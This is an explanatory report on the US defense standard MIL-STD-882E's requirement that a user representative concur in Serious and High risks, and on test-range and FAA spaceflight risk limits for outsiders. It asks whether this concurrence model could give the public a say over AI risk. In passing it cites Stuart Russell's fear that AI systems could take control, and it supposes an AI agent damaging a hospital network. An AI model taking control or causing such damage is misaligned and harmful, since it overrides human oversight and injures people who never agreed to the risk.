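# User representative concurrence in MIL-STD-882E and consent from those exposed to AI risk

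## What concurrence means and why it is raised for AI

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E, is a standard that defense programs use to find and reduce dangers in the systems they build, including software. It requires a user representative to concur before a defense official accepts a Serious or High risk. To concur is to agree formally that the people exposed may face the risk. The representative is a command or agency that is responsible for those people and equal in rank to the official who accepts the risk.

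Critics of AI companies complain that a few firms are taking a risk on behalf of everyone else, and that nobody exposed to the risk has agreed to it. The concurrence rule seems designed to address this complaint, but it is less clear whether it could, because the military wrote the rule for its own people.

### Hazards, mishaps and acceptable risk

MIL-STD-882E defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap. A mishap is an event or chain of events that unintentionally kills, injures or sickens people, destroys or damages property, or harms the environment. For example, a worn brake line is a hazard, and a crash it causes is a mishap. Risk combines the severity of the mishap with its probability.

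The word "unintentionally" matters more for AI than for brakes. A missile destroying its target is not a mishap, and on a plain reading, neither is a fraud that someone deliberately commits with a chatbot's help. Anyone who applies these definitions to AI has to decide whether deliberate misuse by an outsider counts as a mishap, since the outsider intended it but the developer did not.

Risk acceptance is the decision to expose people, equipment or the environment to the risk that remains after engineers have finished reducing it. The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. The definition sets no numerical threshold, so whether a risk is acceptable depends on who has the authority to accept it and who else has to agree.

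### From severity and probability to a risk level

Engineers first put each possible mishap into one of four severity categories. Catastrophic covers a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental harm, or a loss of $10 million or more. Critical covers permanent partial disability, injuries that could put at least three people in hospital, or a loss of at least $1 million. Marginal covers an injury that makes someone miss at least one day of work, and Negligible covers lesser injuries. Both also have lower monetary thresholds.

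They then choose a probability level, from Frequent (likely to happen often in the life of one item) down to Improbable (so unlikely that one can assume it may never happen). A sixth level, Eliminated, applies only when the hazard is gone, and no amount of training or protective equipment can earn it. The two ratings meet in a table:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
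|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

If a catastrophic mishap, such as one that could kill someone, is Remote, meaning unlikely but possible in the life of the item, the table rates the risk Serious and the program needs concurrence. If the mishap is Improbable, the next level down, the risk is Medium. The users' representative still takes part in the process at that level, but the official can accept the risk without formal agreement. The border between Remote and Improbable is generally a probability of about one in a million. Nine of the table's twenty cells require concurrence.

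This table's severity scale would cause trouble with AI because its top category starts at a single death, so a hazard that could kill one technician falls in the same column as one that could kill everyone in a city. The standard allows programs to tailor the matrix, with approval, and anyone using it for the largest claimed AI risks would probably have to add columns.

The other feature is that a probability depends on how much exposure it covers. The standard has separate wording for a single item and for a fleet, and people can reasonably expect to see a Remote mishap across a fleet. If an AI model has a one in ten million chance of causing some harm in each conversation, that harm sounds Improbable, but a billion conversations would produce about a hundred cases.

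For software, Department of Defense engineers rate how much control the software has rather than relying on probability alone, because past data cannot show how often a particular software function will fail. Software that runs dangerous hardware without giving anyone a chance to detect a fault and step in is in the highest of five control categories. If a failure of such software could kill someone, the acquisition program must analyze the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and then test it in depth. A program that leaves any of this undone must record the software's contribution to risk as High, and its manager must then either pay for the missing work or seek acceptance of a High risk.

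This approach might suit AI better than the matrix does, but it could be severe. A large language model's behavior comes from billions of learned parameters, which nobody can yet review the way an engineer reviews code. A strict reader could therefore rate such a model High by default wherever it controls dangerous equipment.

### Who accepts each level

The higher the risk, the more senior the official who must accept it. A program manager, who runs a single program, accepts Medium and Low risks. Serious risks go to a program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs. High risks go to the component acquisition executive, the top buying official of a military service or defense agency, or to that official's counterpart for the whole Department of Defense. The department's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on engineering, sets these levels and repeats the requirement for concurrence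 on Serious and High risks. The idea is presumably that a manager who answers for cost and schedule should not alone be able to accept a risk to someone else's life.

The middle level of risk acceptance, which covers Serious risks, is changing hands. In November 2025 Pete Hegseth, whose title is now Secretary of War, announced that portfolio acquisition executives would take over from the program executive offices, as Lopez reported in *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success* (2026). The Air Force made the switch on 4 July 2026, according to AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026), a notice on the service's buying procedures, though the old title stays in its process documents until the relevant policy changes. Hegseth wants the new executives to put time to field first when they make trade-offs. The official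 who accepts a Serious risk will then also be responsible for speed, which makes an independent signature from the users' side more important than before.

Local units can change the labels too. Arnold Engineering Development Complex's *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026), the rulebook of an Air Force test center, renames the standard's Serious risks Medium and lets the head of a group or division accept them. The standard's Medium and Low risks both become Low, and the head of a squadron can accept those. High risks keep their name and go to the center's commander, who can accept one without first coordinating with anyone outside the center. Higher safety offices hear about it within five working days afterwards. For software, the center instead treats Serious risks as High. A test center may have good reasons for these changes, but if the duty to seek concurrence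 depends on a risk's label, whoever draws the risk matrix decides how often concurrence must be sought.

### Four kinds of say

People who face a risk can have more or less say in it. For example, the owner of an apartment building might want to strip asbestos from the stairwell while tenants still live there.

The least the owner can do is tape a notice with the dates to the front door. Tenants can only keep their doors shut or stay with a relative.

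With consultation, the owner first holds a meeting to ask what the tenants think. Their answers can change the plan if they know something the owner does not, for example that a child on the third floor has asthma. But the owner can still carry out the original plan unchanged.

With concurrence, which is stronger, the lease forbids the work until the elected head of the tenants' association signs. The head can refuse to sign without plastic sheeting, an air monitor, and a hotel room for the family on the third floor. But that one signature covers the whole building, including tenants who would have refused, and its value depends on whether the head represents the tenants' views.

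Consent requires the most. Each tenant must be told what the dust can do and be free to refuse, and the work can't start until all of them agree. No tenant then breathes dust against their will, but a single refusal can leave the asbestos in the walls for everyone else. This is partly why philosophers disagree about when each person's consent is owed.

MIL-STD-882E provides concurrence for people in uniform. A pilot cannot use this rule to refuse an aircraft, because the pilot's command agrees on the pilot's behalf. Some places also require consultation, such as the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, where the people who carry out a task must take part in assessing its hazards. When a company or a minister promises the public "a say" over AI, the public has reason to ask which of the four they are offering.

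### Russell's charge

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is a blunt advocate of asking people for consent before exposing them to AI risk. He has studied AI for more than forty years and published one of its best-known textbooks (Bove, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*, 2026). At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he told the news agency AFP that governments were letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", which he called "a total dereliction of duty".

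The fear behind the image is that AI systems will take control and human civilization will become collateral damage. In the same interview, published as Courthouse News' *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, Russell said the companies will not stop by themselves. He believes the chief executives of the main ones all want to "disarm", but that investors would fire any who did it alone. Three earlier summits had produced only voluntary agreements from the companies. Russell therefore puts the duty on governments.

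Seven months later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic after three years, made a similar charge. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) took its title from the accusation. About 100 million people saw Coxon's posts. The posts and their reach are evidence of one insider's alarm and of how far the complaint has spread, but not of how large the risk is.

Russell's comparison to Russian roulette concerns both the size of the risk and permission to impose it. One loaded chamber in six gives a 17 percent chance of death, but in the ordinary game players point the gun at their own heads. Russell gave no probability in the interview, and many people think that extinction from AI is far less likely than one in six. The point about permission holds even if the probability is much lower. Under the military's own risk table, a mishap that could kill even one person needs concurrence unless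 it is Improbable. Anyone who wants to exempt an AI release on those terms has to defend a probability below about one in a million for each deadly hazard over the whole period of exposure.

A defender of the companies could object that the same table would also require formal concurrence for cars and ladders, which are sold without it. The objection has force, because thresholds that work for a missile program might block nearly all consumer products if a government applied them there. But it mostly concerns where to set the threshold. People who buy a ladder have at least chosen it, and the objection doesn't settle whether people who bear a grave risk for someone else's project should have a representative at all.

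### What the defense case has and AI lacks

The military rule depends on facts about military life that are mostly missing for AI, such as a shared employer. A sailor and the office that buys the ship's missiles work for the same department, and if a missile injures the sailor, much of the cost comes back to that department. (The standard counts personal injury and illness in its definition of monetary loss.) A patient whose hospital goes offline because an AI agent damaged its network has no employer in common with the agent's developer. The patient bears the loss first, though the developer may face a lawsuit later.

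The sailor has also had training. The standard ranks training below design changes, safety devices and alarms, alongside signs, procedures and protective gear, but it still helps. A gun crew can learn where not to stand, but nobody can train the whole public in the equivalent for AI, even if one exists.

The military official who accepts a risk and the user representative who concurs ultimately answer to a common superior, who can settle a dispute between them. An AI company and the people it exposes to risk have no such superior. A national government could play a similar role within its own country, but many of the people exposed live under other governments.

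Last, people near a weapon generally know they are near it. Someone who has never used a chatbot may still have a job application read by one, or depend on a power company whose network an AI system could attack, and may never learn of either. The rule covers only known hazards, so a developer who has not looked for a hazard has nothing to present to a representative. People who do not know they are exposed also have no reason to ask for a representative.

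## How concurrence works in the Defense Department

People can concur only in risks that engineers have found, so the procedure starts with a hazard tracking system. Every defense program keeps this database, which records each hazard, the mishap it could cause, the fixes the engineers have chosen and their rating of the risk. They rate each risk more than once. The initial risk is the first estimate and stays fixed as a baseline. The target risk is the level the program manager plans to reach. The event risk applies to one version of the system on one occasion, such as a test or a demonstration, and somebody must accept it before that occasion.

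Under paragraph 4.3.7 of MIL-STD-882E, if a risk is still Serious or High when people are about to be exposed to it, the program must obtain the user representative's concurrence before the acceptance authority can accept the risk. The representative also takes part in the process throughout the system's life, so users should hear about a hazard before the program requests concurrence.

The acceptance then goes into the log. The government keeps the supporting documents for the life of the system, along with details of the exact configuration that the official approved. The standard's mandatory list of log entries includes risk acceptances but not concurrences. Programs presumably keep the signed letters, but a program could follow the list exactly and have no entry showing who spoke for the users or whether that representative refused at first.

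Gill (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, told a conference of systems engineers that a risk acceptance holds only for a given configuration, set of operating limits and environment. If the same hazard poses a greater risk at a later event, the program has to seek acceptance again.

### Who the user representative is

Paragraph 3.2.49 defines the user representative by type of event. A fielding event places the system into operational use with military units. For fielding, the representative is a command or agency that the department has formally designated through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), its former process for deciding what new equipment the armed forces needed. For any other event, the representative is the command or agency responsible for the people, equipment and environment that will be exposed to the risk.

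*ESOH Risk Management for Fielded Systems* (Forbes, 2015), an Air Force headquarters briefing on environment, safety and occupational health, gives examples of fielding and non-fielding events. Fielding includes the point when a unit can first use the system and the system's "bed down" at a base. Non-fielding events include tests, user trials in the field and air shows.

The standard gives no reason for the split, but a sensible one is that before a test, the program can list the people who will be near the equipment, and they already have a commander. A fielded weapon, however, may stay in service for decades, and many of its eventual users have not enlisted yet, so someone has to speak for them.

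The equal-rank rule applies to every event. Forbes's examples pair a general with another general, or with a member of the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of career civil servants. The rule is presumably meant to keep a colonel from having to refuse a general. But a general can have one star or four, so matching people by category alone could still leave a wide gap in rank.

In joint programs, where several services buy a system together, a user representative from each participating service must concur in every Serious or High risk, according to Gill. However, under the Department of Defense's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (DoDI 5000.88, 2020), only officials of the lead service or agency can accept the risk. Concurrence is therefore the only formal decision the other services have over a danger to their own people.

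### One hazard from discovery to signatures

Suppose the Army and the Marine Corps buy an armored vehicle together and the Army leads the program. The vehicle has a large lithium battery beneath the crew compartment. Engineers discover that a cell can overheat during charging and leak toxic gas into the compartment. The gas could kill the crew, so the severity is Catastrophic. The engineers judge the probability of the mishap to be Occasional with the prototype battery, which makes the risk High.

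The cheapest remedy is a label telling the crew to stay outside while the vehicle charges. The standard advises against relying on signs, procedures, training and protective gear alone when a mishap could kill or badly injure someone. The engineers therefore design a vent that carries gas outside and an automatic cut-off that stops charging when a cell gets hot. Neither will be ready for the first field test, and the program manager does not want to postpone the test.

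Soldiers and Marines will both ride in the prototype, so the program sends the hazard record to the two commands responsible for them. The Army command concurs on the condition that nobody sits inside during charging. The Marine command also wants a gas alarm, and the program fits one. After both commands concur, the Army's acquisition executive accepts the High risk for this test only.

Before fielding, the engineers install the cut-off and the vent, test them and record the results. The mishap's probability is now Remote and its risk Serious, so a program executive officer can accept the risk. The two commands that the department designated to represent the vehicle's users concur. These may not be the commands that agreed to the test.

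Two years later, mechanics report that salt air corrodes the cut-off. The engineers raise the mishap's probability back to Occasional, and the program has to seek a new risk acceptance at the higher level.

| Event | Risk level | Who must concur | Who then accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field test of the prototype | High | The commands responsible for the soldiers and the Marines in the test | Army acquisition executive |
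| Fielding with the cut-off and vent | Serious | The designated representatives of Army and Marine Corps users | Army program executive officer |
| Corrosion found in service | High | The same designated representatives | Army acquisition executive |

A program manager who is behind schedule has a reason to hope that the engineers will rate a mishap Improbable before the system is fielded, because that rating makes the risk Medium at most, and a Medium risk doesn't need the user representative's concurrence.

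### Where the requirement came from

The requirement took its present form between 2006 and 2012. In October 2006, Patricia Huheey's *Acquisition Environment, Safety, and Occupational Health (ESOH)* described a draft Pentagon policy that would require the user representative to concur formally in all Serious and High risk acceptances. Huheey, who led the office's work on safety in acquisition, presented the draft as a clarification of existing requirements.

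Huheey also showed a scorecard for rating how well programs managed their hazards. A system in service with an unaccepted Serious or High risk scored red. One with a formally accepted High risk scored yellow and could not score green while the risk remained. The Pentagon's safety staff evidently did not consider a High risk satisfactory just because someone had formally accepted it.

On 7 March 2007 the department began requiring that the risk from a known hazard be accepted before any exposure to it, according to *MIL-STD-882E*, a talk on the standard's definitions (Rodriguez, 2012). The previous edition of the standard, from 2000, relied on "residual" risk, the risk left after engineers had tried everything. An official accepted that risk at a single point, so a test crew could face a hazard that nobody had yet accepted. The approach also encouraged programs to mark a hazard as closed and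 stop trying to reduce it. The 2012 edition dropped the term "residual."

Concurrence couldn't be meaningful until the timing changed, because users who learn of a hazard after the test can't prevent their exposure to it.

On 8 December 2008, the department combined two requirements in its main acquisition instruction, DoDI 5000.02. Risks had to be accepted before exposure, and the user representative had to formally concur before any Serious or High risk was accepted (quoted in Gill). The concurrence requirement was therefore binding on programs more than three years before it appeared in MIL-STD-882E.

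Work on a new edition of the standard had been under way since 2003, and supporting the 2008 instruction became one of its aims, according to *MIL-STD-882E*, Walker's (2012) history of the rewrite. In 2011 each service sent one voting representative to go through the text paragraph by paragraph, and every change needed a unanimous vote. The group also worked through 522 comments from a single round of review. The department published the new edition on 11 May 2012. Any service could have blocked a change, so all of them at least assented to the equal-rank rule and the duty to obtain concurrence.

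Later editions of the instruction kept the requirement. The U.S. Air Force (2014) quoted it from an interim version dated November 2013, and Forbes from the January 2015 version.

### Whether a representative can block a risk

Forbes explained that the requirement gives users a formal role because "it is the users, not those in the Acquisition chain", who will face the risk once an official accepts it. For example, an acquisition official who accepts the risk of a faulty ejection seat will probably never sit in it. Forbes concluded that users "can prevent acceptance of a risk that they find unacceptable".

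Gill seems to describe a much weaker form of concurrence, calling formal concurrence "a recommendation to the acceptance authority". If that means an official can accept the risk despite the users' refusal, concurrence is only documented consultation.

Gill goes on to say in the same sentence that the acceptance authority "can decide against accepting the risk", which suggests a milder reading. Gill is describing a case in which the users agree and the official still declines. Gill never claims that an official may accept a risk after the users have refused, and the same talk lists their concurrence as a requirement before acceptance. On this reading the two accounts are compatible, and a Serious or High risk can be accepted only if both the users and the official agree.

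The wording of the rule also supports Forbes's reading. An official who accepted a High risk over a representative's refusal would skip a step that both the standard and DoDI 5000.88 require. Forbes worked in the Air Force's acquisition headquarters and was describing his own service's policy, whereas Gill was a consultant at Booz Allen Hamilton explaining a standard that was five months old. Neither set of slides is binding, but Forbes's slides are the better guide to how at least one service understood the representative's power.

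The two paragraphs of the standard, however, set no deadline for the representative's answer, do not require reasons, and provide no procedure for settling a disagreement. The requirement is department policy rather than an act of Congress, and DoDI 5000.88 allows tailoring for each of the department's routes for buying equipment. Neither Gill nor Forbes reports a case in which a representative refused. Their talks are good evidence of what officials thought the rule meant, but not of how often anyone has used it.

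Concurrence covers only risks that come from the system. Forbes notes that operational commanders can accept operational risks without asking anyone in acquisition. A user representative could thus refuse concurrence for a defective parachute, and the same command could later order a jump in bad weather with working parachutes.

### Systems already in use

The rule is easiest to follow while a system is in development. If the representative refuses, the test does not go ahead, and the people who would have taken part are no worse off. The rule is harder to follow when a hazard is found in a fleet already in service, because crews are using the aircraft and the instruction forbids exposing them to a known hazard that nobody has accepted. Forbes called this an "impossible situation", because the department would have to obtain an acceptance instantly or stop using the whole fleet.

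The Air Force published its procedure on 18 September 2015. When a program manager identifies a High risk that nobody has accepted, the manager must notify the component acquisition executive and the commander of the lead command for that aircraft within 24 hours. The commander serves as the user representative. The notice creates an interim acceptance of the risk unless the executive or the user representative objects. The program manager chooses how long the interim acceptance lasts, typically several days.

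During those days the manager warns the units that use the system and looks for changes in procedure that might lower the risk a little. The manager then has to submit a fuller request for a second, longer period, while engineers work out whether a physical change could lower the risk, what it would cost and how long it would take. The manager can ask for extensions. If no further reduction is possible, the final acceptance can run for the rest of the system's life.

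Before fielding, the official cannot accept a risk without the user representative's concurrence, so people are not exposed to the hazard until the representative concurs. Under the interim step in the 2015 procedure, crews keep flying even if the representative does not reply. There is a fair case for this, since the crews were already flying with the same hazard and a first report may turn out to be wrong. But the program manager, who answers for the system's cost and schedule, also decides how long the interim period lasts.

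For aircraft, the manager can recommend temporarily grounding the fleet. The acquisition executive then has 24 hours to tell the commanders who use the aircraft whether he or she supports the recommendation. An executive who does not support it must first get the user representative's concurrence and then accept the High risk. Flights continue if both agree to accept the risk.

If either refuses, the decision passes to the commander of each command that flies the aircraft. Each commander decides whether to ground that command's share of the fleet or to accept the High risk and keep flying. The program manager, the acquisition executive and the user representative have no authority to ground a fleet. If two commands fly the same model of transport and the representative refuses to concur, one command could ground its aircraft while the other keeps flying with crews whose own representative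 rejected the risk.

A refusal under this procedure therefore prevents the acquisition side from accepting the risk, but does not by itself keep anyone out of the aircraft. A commander who keeps flying becomes responsible for accepting the risk personally and cannot rely on a signature from the acquisition office.

Gill described a similar overlap in 2012. For systems in service, the operational commander's decision about risk is, in effect, the users' concurrence or non-concurrence, while formal acceptance stays with the acquisition side. Gill advised both sides to insist on a fixed period for finding money and making the repair. He also advised them to require immediate warnings, training and protective equipment in the meantime, so that crews would know about the danger even if these measures reduced it only slightly.

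### Commanders and crews

Forbes describes users as operators and maintainers, but under the rule their command decides whether to concur. A general can concur without polling the crews or telling them what the hazard is. The standard calls for the program office and the "user community" to maintain effective communications after fielding. A mechanic who notices corrosion should therefore have some way to report it, but doesn't get a vote on concurrence, even if they think the resulting risk is too high.

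Commanders also want the equipment. By definition, the representative for a fielding event is the organization that speaks for users when the department decides what to develop and buy. The general asked to concur may have spent years requesting the weapon. Gill remarks that grounding a fleet is generally unacceptable to the warfighter because of mission requirements, which suggests that pressure to keep using a system can also come from the users' side.

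A commander's desire for new equipment is partly a conflict of interest, but going without the equipment can also endanger crews. A squadron that waits for a safer helicopter keeps flying the old one, which may be worse, or goes to war with too few helicopters. A commander who could lose people either way has good reason to weigh those dangers carefully against the new hazard. Acquisition officials know less about the missions, and individual crew members may know less about the alternatives.

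Still, the commander and the crew can have different reasons for accepting or refusing a risk. A commander who has to report a unit ready by next month might accept a toxic-gas risk that the people sitting above the battery would refuse. The equal-rank rule helps the commander resist pressure from the acquisition side, but it doesn't help a sergeant who disagrees with the commander.

### The rule in 2026

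The concurrence rule has moved since Forbes described it. DoDI 5000.88 now requires formal concurrence for Serious and High risks, and a 2022 amendment confirmed that the engineering rules in the old DoDI 5000.02 had moved there. *Operation of the Adaptive Acquisition Framework* (2020), which replaced the old DoDI 5000.02, requires the program manager to decide which risks to accept "in consultation with the user representative" but does not mention concurrence. Because this is the best-known instruction, a reader who consults only it could conclude that the rule has been dropped.

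The two instructions are consistent if consultation is the minimum for every risk and concurrence is an extra requirement for the worst ones. This consistency matters because, under the standard as published in 2012, DoDI 5000.02 takes precedence wherever the two conflict. If the department removed the sentence on concurrence from DoDI 5000.88, an official could argue that consultation was enough and that the standard's stronger wording no longer applied.

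That has not happened. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, amended the 5000.02 instruction again on 8 April 2026. But its official list of instructions, *DoW Issuances*, shows no changes to DoDI 5000.88 since it was issued in November 2020.

The switch from program executive officers to portfolio acquisition executives has moved faster. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force, Space Force Introduce First Acquisition Portfolios in Reform Push* reported that many considered the old structure siloed and inefficient. The reform began with seven of the new executives across the Air Force and Space Force. It has since reached all 17 Air Force portfolios, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force delivers on acquisition transformation, redesignates executives as PAEs*.

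The new title probably makes little legal difference to concurrence. DoDI 5000.88 assigns Serious risks to the "program executive officer-level", a phrase loose enough to cover a successor position with a different title. If the new executives are more senior than the officers they replaced, the equal-rank rule would require the users to send someone more senior too.

A new edition of the standard has been slow to arrive. In 2021 the department set up a working group to decide whether to revise 882E, cancel it in favor of a non-government standard, or replace parts of it. An early timeline presented at a conference of the NDIA, an association of defense companies, ended with a first draft of MIL-STD-882F. By October 2024 the plan was less definite. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a progress report from the Pentagon's engineering office, wrote that reviewers had found 62 gaps in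 the standard and that the Air Force would prepare 882F only if the working group recommended a revision and a higher council approved it.

The 2012 edition, as amended by Change 1 of 27 September 2023, seems to be still in force. GlobalSpec's technical standards catalog entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists Change 1 as the most current version. The Arnold test center's rulebook, which the U.S. Air Force (2026) issued on 1 May, still refers to 882E.

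The most awkward problem is that, for fielding events, the definition of the user representative depends on a designation made through JCIDS, which no longer exists. The department ordered its end in August 2025. A new joint requirements process replaced it on 15 January 2026, according to the *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the department's acquisition university.

The new process may not provide a substitute. The U.S. Air Force describes the process as focused on operational problems that several services share, the design of the joint force and the needs of the commands that fight wars. In a separate notice, the Air Force explains that the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a panel of senior officers, has stopped validating some requirements that it used to review. A service that buys a truck for its own troops may therefore have less contact with the joint process than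 before, and fewer occasions to have a representative designated there.

The problem does not affect tests and demonstrations, because their representative is whichever command is responsible for the people at risk. Systems that already had a designated representative can presumably keep it. For a new system, someone will have to choose a representative on other grounds until the department rewrites the definition. The service buying the system could make that choice, and its own officials would then ask the representative to concur.

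## How defense and spaceflight rules treat people who are not users

A user representative speaks for the people who operate and maintain a system, but the system can also kill people who have nothing to do with it. A pallet could fall from a cargo plane onto a house, or a test missile could come down on a ranch. MIL-STD-882E requires engineers to count these people but doesn't assign anyone to agree to the risk on their behalf. The rules for test ranges and commercial rockets limit how much risk such outsiders may face, but mostly don't require anyone to get their consent either.

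### The public in MIL-STD-882E

Paragraph 4.3.2 of MIL-STD-882E requires programs to consider how hazards could affect "the public" throughout a system's life. The rule against exposing "people" to a risk that nobody has accepted is broad enough to cover anyone, and the severity table does not specify whose death counts. A hazard that endangers only people who are not users can therefore need the user representative's concurrence.

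The user representative who must concur may not represent the people at risk. Suppose the latch on a cargo plane's ramp can fail in flight and drop a pallet, endangering people in the houses below but not the crew. Before fielding the plane, the program must seek concurrence from the command that represents the crews. That command might well refuse, since it would not want cargo to fall on houses. But it has no special standing to accept this risk, because its own people are not the ones in danger.

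The definition for tests looks more promising because it does not require the agency responsible for the exposed "personnel, equipment, and environment" to be military. A county government is arguably the agency responsible for a ranch next to a test site.

The definition of a user representative in MIL-STD-882E probably doesn't cover people who live outside a military base. It refers to "personnel," which usually means people who work for an organization, and the standard has other words for everyone else. A county also fits the role poorly because it isn't responsible for the equipment under test. The representative must be equal in rank to the official who accepts the risk, and nobody has worked out how a county commissioner ranks against an Army acquisition executive. The definition might cover families in base housing, because a base commander has some responsibility for them.

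The best evidence for reading "personnel" more broadly comes from the previous edition. The Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000) opened with a commitment to protect "private and public personnel" as well as public property. The 2012 foreword shortened the phrase to "personnel". In 2000 the department evidently used the word for some people outside government, though these may have been only contractors' employees.

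### Change 1 and civilian harm

The department returned to the subject because of a plan to reduce civilian harm, which the Secretary of Defense had approved in August 2022. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) reports that action 4.k of the plan required officials to update MIL-STD-882E by the end of the 2023 fiscal year. The department published the update, Change 1, in September 2023, three days before the deadline. Safety reviews of future weapons were to cover features that could spare civilians, such as a way to make a weapon safe, a way to abort it after launch, and an adjustable explosive yield.

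The additions Hales lists are modest. The foreword now includes "mitigating risk of civilian harm" among the department's commitments, and the standard now defines civilian harm. Requirements on civilian harm, like community noise standards, are now listed as examples of the requirements a program must identify, write into its specifications and pass on to subcontractors. None of the new wording mentions the three features in the plan. Hales describes no change to the user representative or to concurrence, so civilian harm is now among the design requirements, but civilians still have no representative.

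The definition also does not cover the ranch, because it is limited to deaths, injuries and damage to civilian property that result from military operations "during the conduct of hostilities", and a peacetime missile test is not hostilities. Change 1 mainly concerns people near a future target. Nobody can poll them because nobody knows yet who they are, but the department could still have named an official to argue for them when a program accepts a risk.

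Later policy has widened the definition without adding such an official. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, quote the department's December 2023 instruction, which drops the reference to hostilities and covers military operations in general. It is unclear whether a weapons test counts as an operation. DeLuca and Vega also describe teams that advise planners on the civilian environment and a center that supports commands with analysis and training. Both should help commanders understand what an attack would do to a city's water or power, but neither has to concur before anyone accepts a risk.

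### Numerical limits on test ranges

Missile ranges instead limit the risk to the people around them. The Range Commanders Council's *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2023), known as RCC 321, sets these limits for rocket launches, missile intercepts, artillery and reentry, using two measures. Individual risk is the chance that a given person becomes a casualty, meaning seriously injured or killed. Collective risk is the expected number of casualties among everyone exposed, which is the sum of their individual risks.

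For the general public, the individual limit is a one in a million chance of becoming a casualty per mission, and the collective limit is 0.0001 expected casualties per mission, or one casualty in 10,000 such missions. A range needs both limits because a mission can meet the individual limit and still exceed the collective one. If a rocket flies over a town of 50,000 people and each has a one in 100 million chance of becoming a casualty, each person's risk is a hundredth of the individual limit. But the collective risk is 50,000 divided by 100 million, or 0.0005 expected casualties, which is five times the collective limit.

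Conversely, with only a collective limit, a range could put most of the danger on a few households. If each member of a ranch family of four faces a risk of five in a million, the family's collective risk is only 0.00002, but each person's risk is five times the individual limit.

People who are essential to the mission have an individual risk limit of one in 100,000, ten times the public's, and a collective limit of 0.0003. RCC 321 also recognizes neighboring operations personnel, who are not part of the mission but do safety, security or other critical work at the site. The range has to tell them about the operation. They have the same individual limit as mission-essential workers and a collective limit of 0.0002.

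The Range Commanders Council justifies these differences by comparing the risks with ones that people already run. The council says the public should face no more than the background risk from comparable involuntary activities that the government controls and that serve a vital national interest. Mission-essential workers should face no more risk than people in other high-risk occupations. The council calls the public's acceptance of risk "involuntary" and the workers' acceptance "voluntary". A critic could reply that the public never agreed to the background risks either, so matching them shows that a new risk is ordinary but not that anyone has accepted it.

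Collective risk is also the same for a one in 10,000 chance of one casualty and a one in a million chance of a hundred. The council considers the accident with a hundred casualties worse, so it adds a limit on catastrophes, under which the tolerable probability falls faster than the number of casualties rises.

### Passengers and bystanders in commercial spaceflight

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches in the United States, treats people on board differently from people on the ground. Congress called for informed consent in a 2004 law, and the FAA's *Human Space Flight Requirements for Crew and Space Flight Participants* applied it to crews and passengers.

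Under 14 CFR 460.45, an operator must tell passengers in writing about each known hazard that could kill or seriously injure them, and about the vehicle's safety record. The operator must also say that there are unknown hazards and that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe. Passengers can then ask questions in person. Those who still want to fly sign a consent form that names the vehicle and states that they are on board voluntarily. Section 460.45 sets no maximum risk for a passenger. The concurrence rule in MIL-STD-882E does not require a warning about unknown hazards.

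People on the ground do not sign anything, but an operator can launch only if every risk to the public meets the criteria in 14 CFR 450.101, according to FAA guidance. The regulation limits collective risk to 0.0001 expected casualties for the public, excluding people in aircraft, and 0.0002 for neighboring operations personnel. The individual risk limits for these groups are one in a million and one in 100,000, respectively. All four figures match those in RCC 321.

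| Class of person | Individual limit per flight | Collective limit per flight (expected casualties) | What they are told or asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | Public warnings for some areas; no request for agreement |
| Neighboring operations personnel | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 | Notice of the operation |
| Mission-essential personnel (RCC 321 only) | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | Exposure comes with the job |
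| Passengers on a commercial spacecraft | None | None | Full disclosure, then written consent |

### Whether outsiders trade a say for stricter limits

The table suggests that people who choose to be near a rocket learn about the danger and may accept more of it, while everyone else gets a stricter risk limit instead of a say. This describes passengers and the general public fairly well, but it describes the groups in between less well.

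A soldier who works on a missile test under orders counts as a voluntary risk-taker in RCC 321. The soldier may have chosen to enlist, but the range does not have to ask whether he or she agrees to this test. Neighboring personnel have even less choice. *Streamlined Launch and Reentry Licensing Requirements* (2019), the FAA's proposal in the Federal Register, defined them as members of the public who are at a launch site or an adjacent one. A guard at one company's pad may have no stake in the rocket next door, yet the individual risk limit for the guard is ten times the limit for someone in town. The limit is presumably higher because clearing every neighboring site for each launch would be expensive. Notifying the guard of a launch helps him or her take cover, but it is not the same as asking for consent.

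MIL-STD-882E gives outsiders neither a stricter risk limit nor a say. Its matrix rates the death of a bystander the same as the death of a crew member. A missile program that tests at a national range will normally also have to deal with RCC 321, but that standard covers flight hazards at the range, not the missile's later service.

The limits also allow a mission to expose the public, without anyone agreeing on its behalf, to more risk than would require concurrence for a crew. RCC 321 recommends a collective limit of 0.00003 expected deaths among the public per mission. If any accident would kill one person, a flight at that limit has a three in 100,000 chance of killing someone. That is about thirty times the probability, roughly one in a million, at which MIL-STD-882E starts to require concurrence for a deadly mishap. The comparison is rough because the standard measures probability over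 the life of an item, though a missile flies only once.

Outsiders sometimes have a say through their local government. RCC 321 says that local agreements "should govern" if a range has them and has explained the standard to local representatives. These agreements rank below federal and state law but above RCC 321, so a county could presumably negotiate a tighter limit. However, the council does not require a range to seek an agreement, and a ranch family depends on the county to protect its interests.

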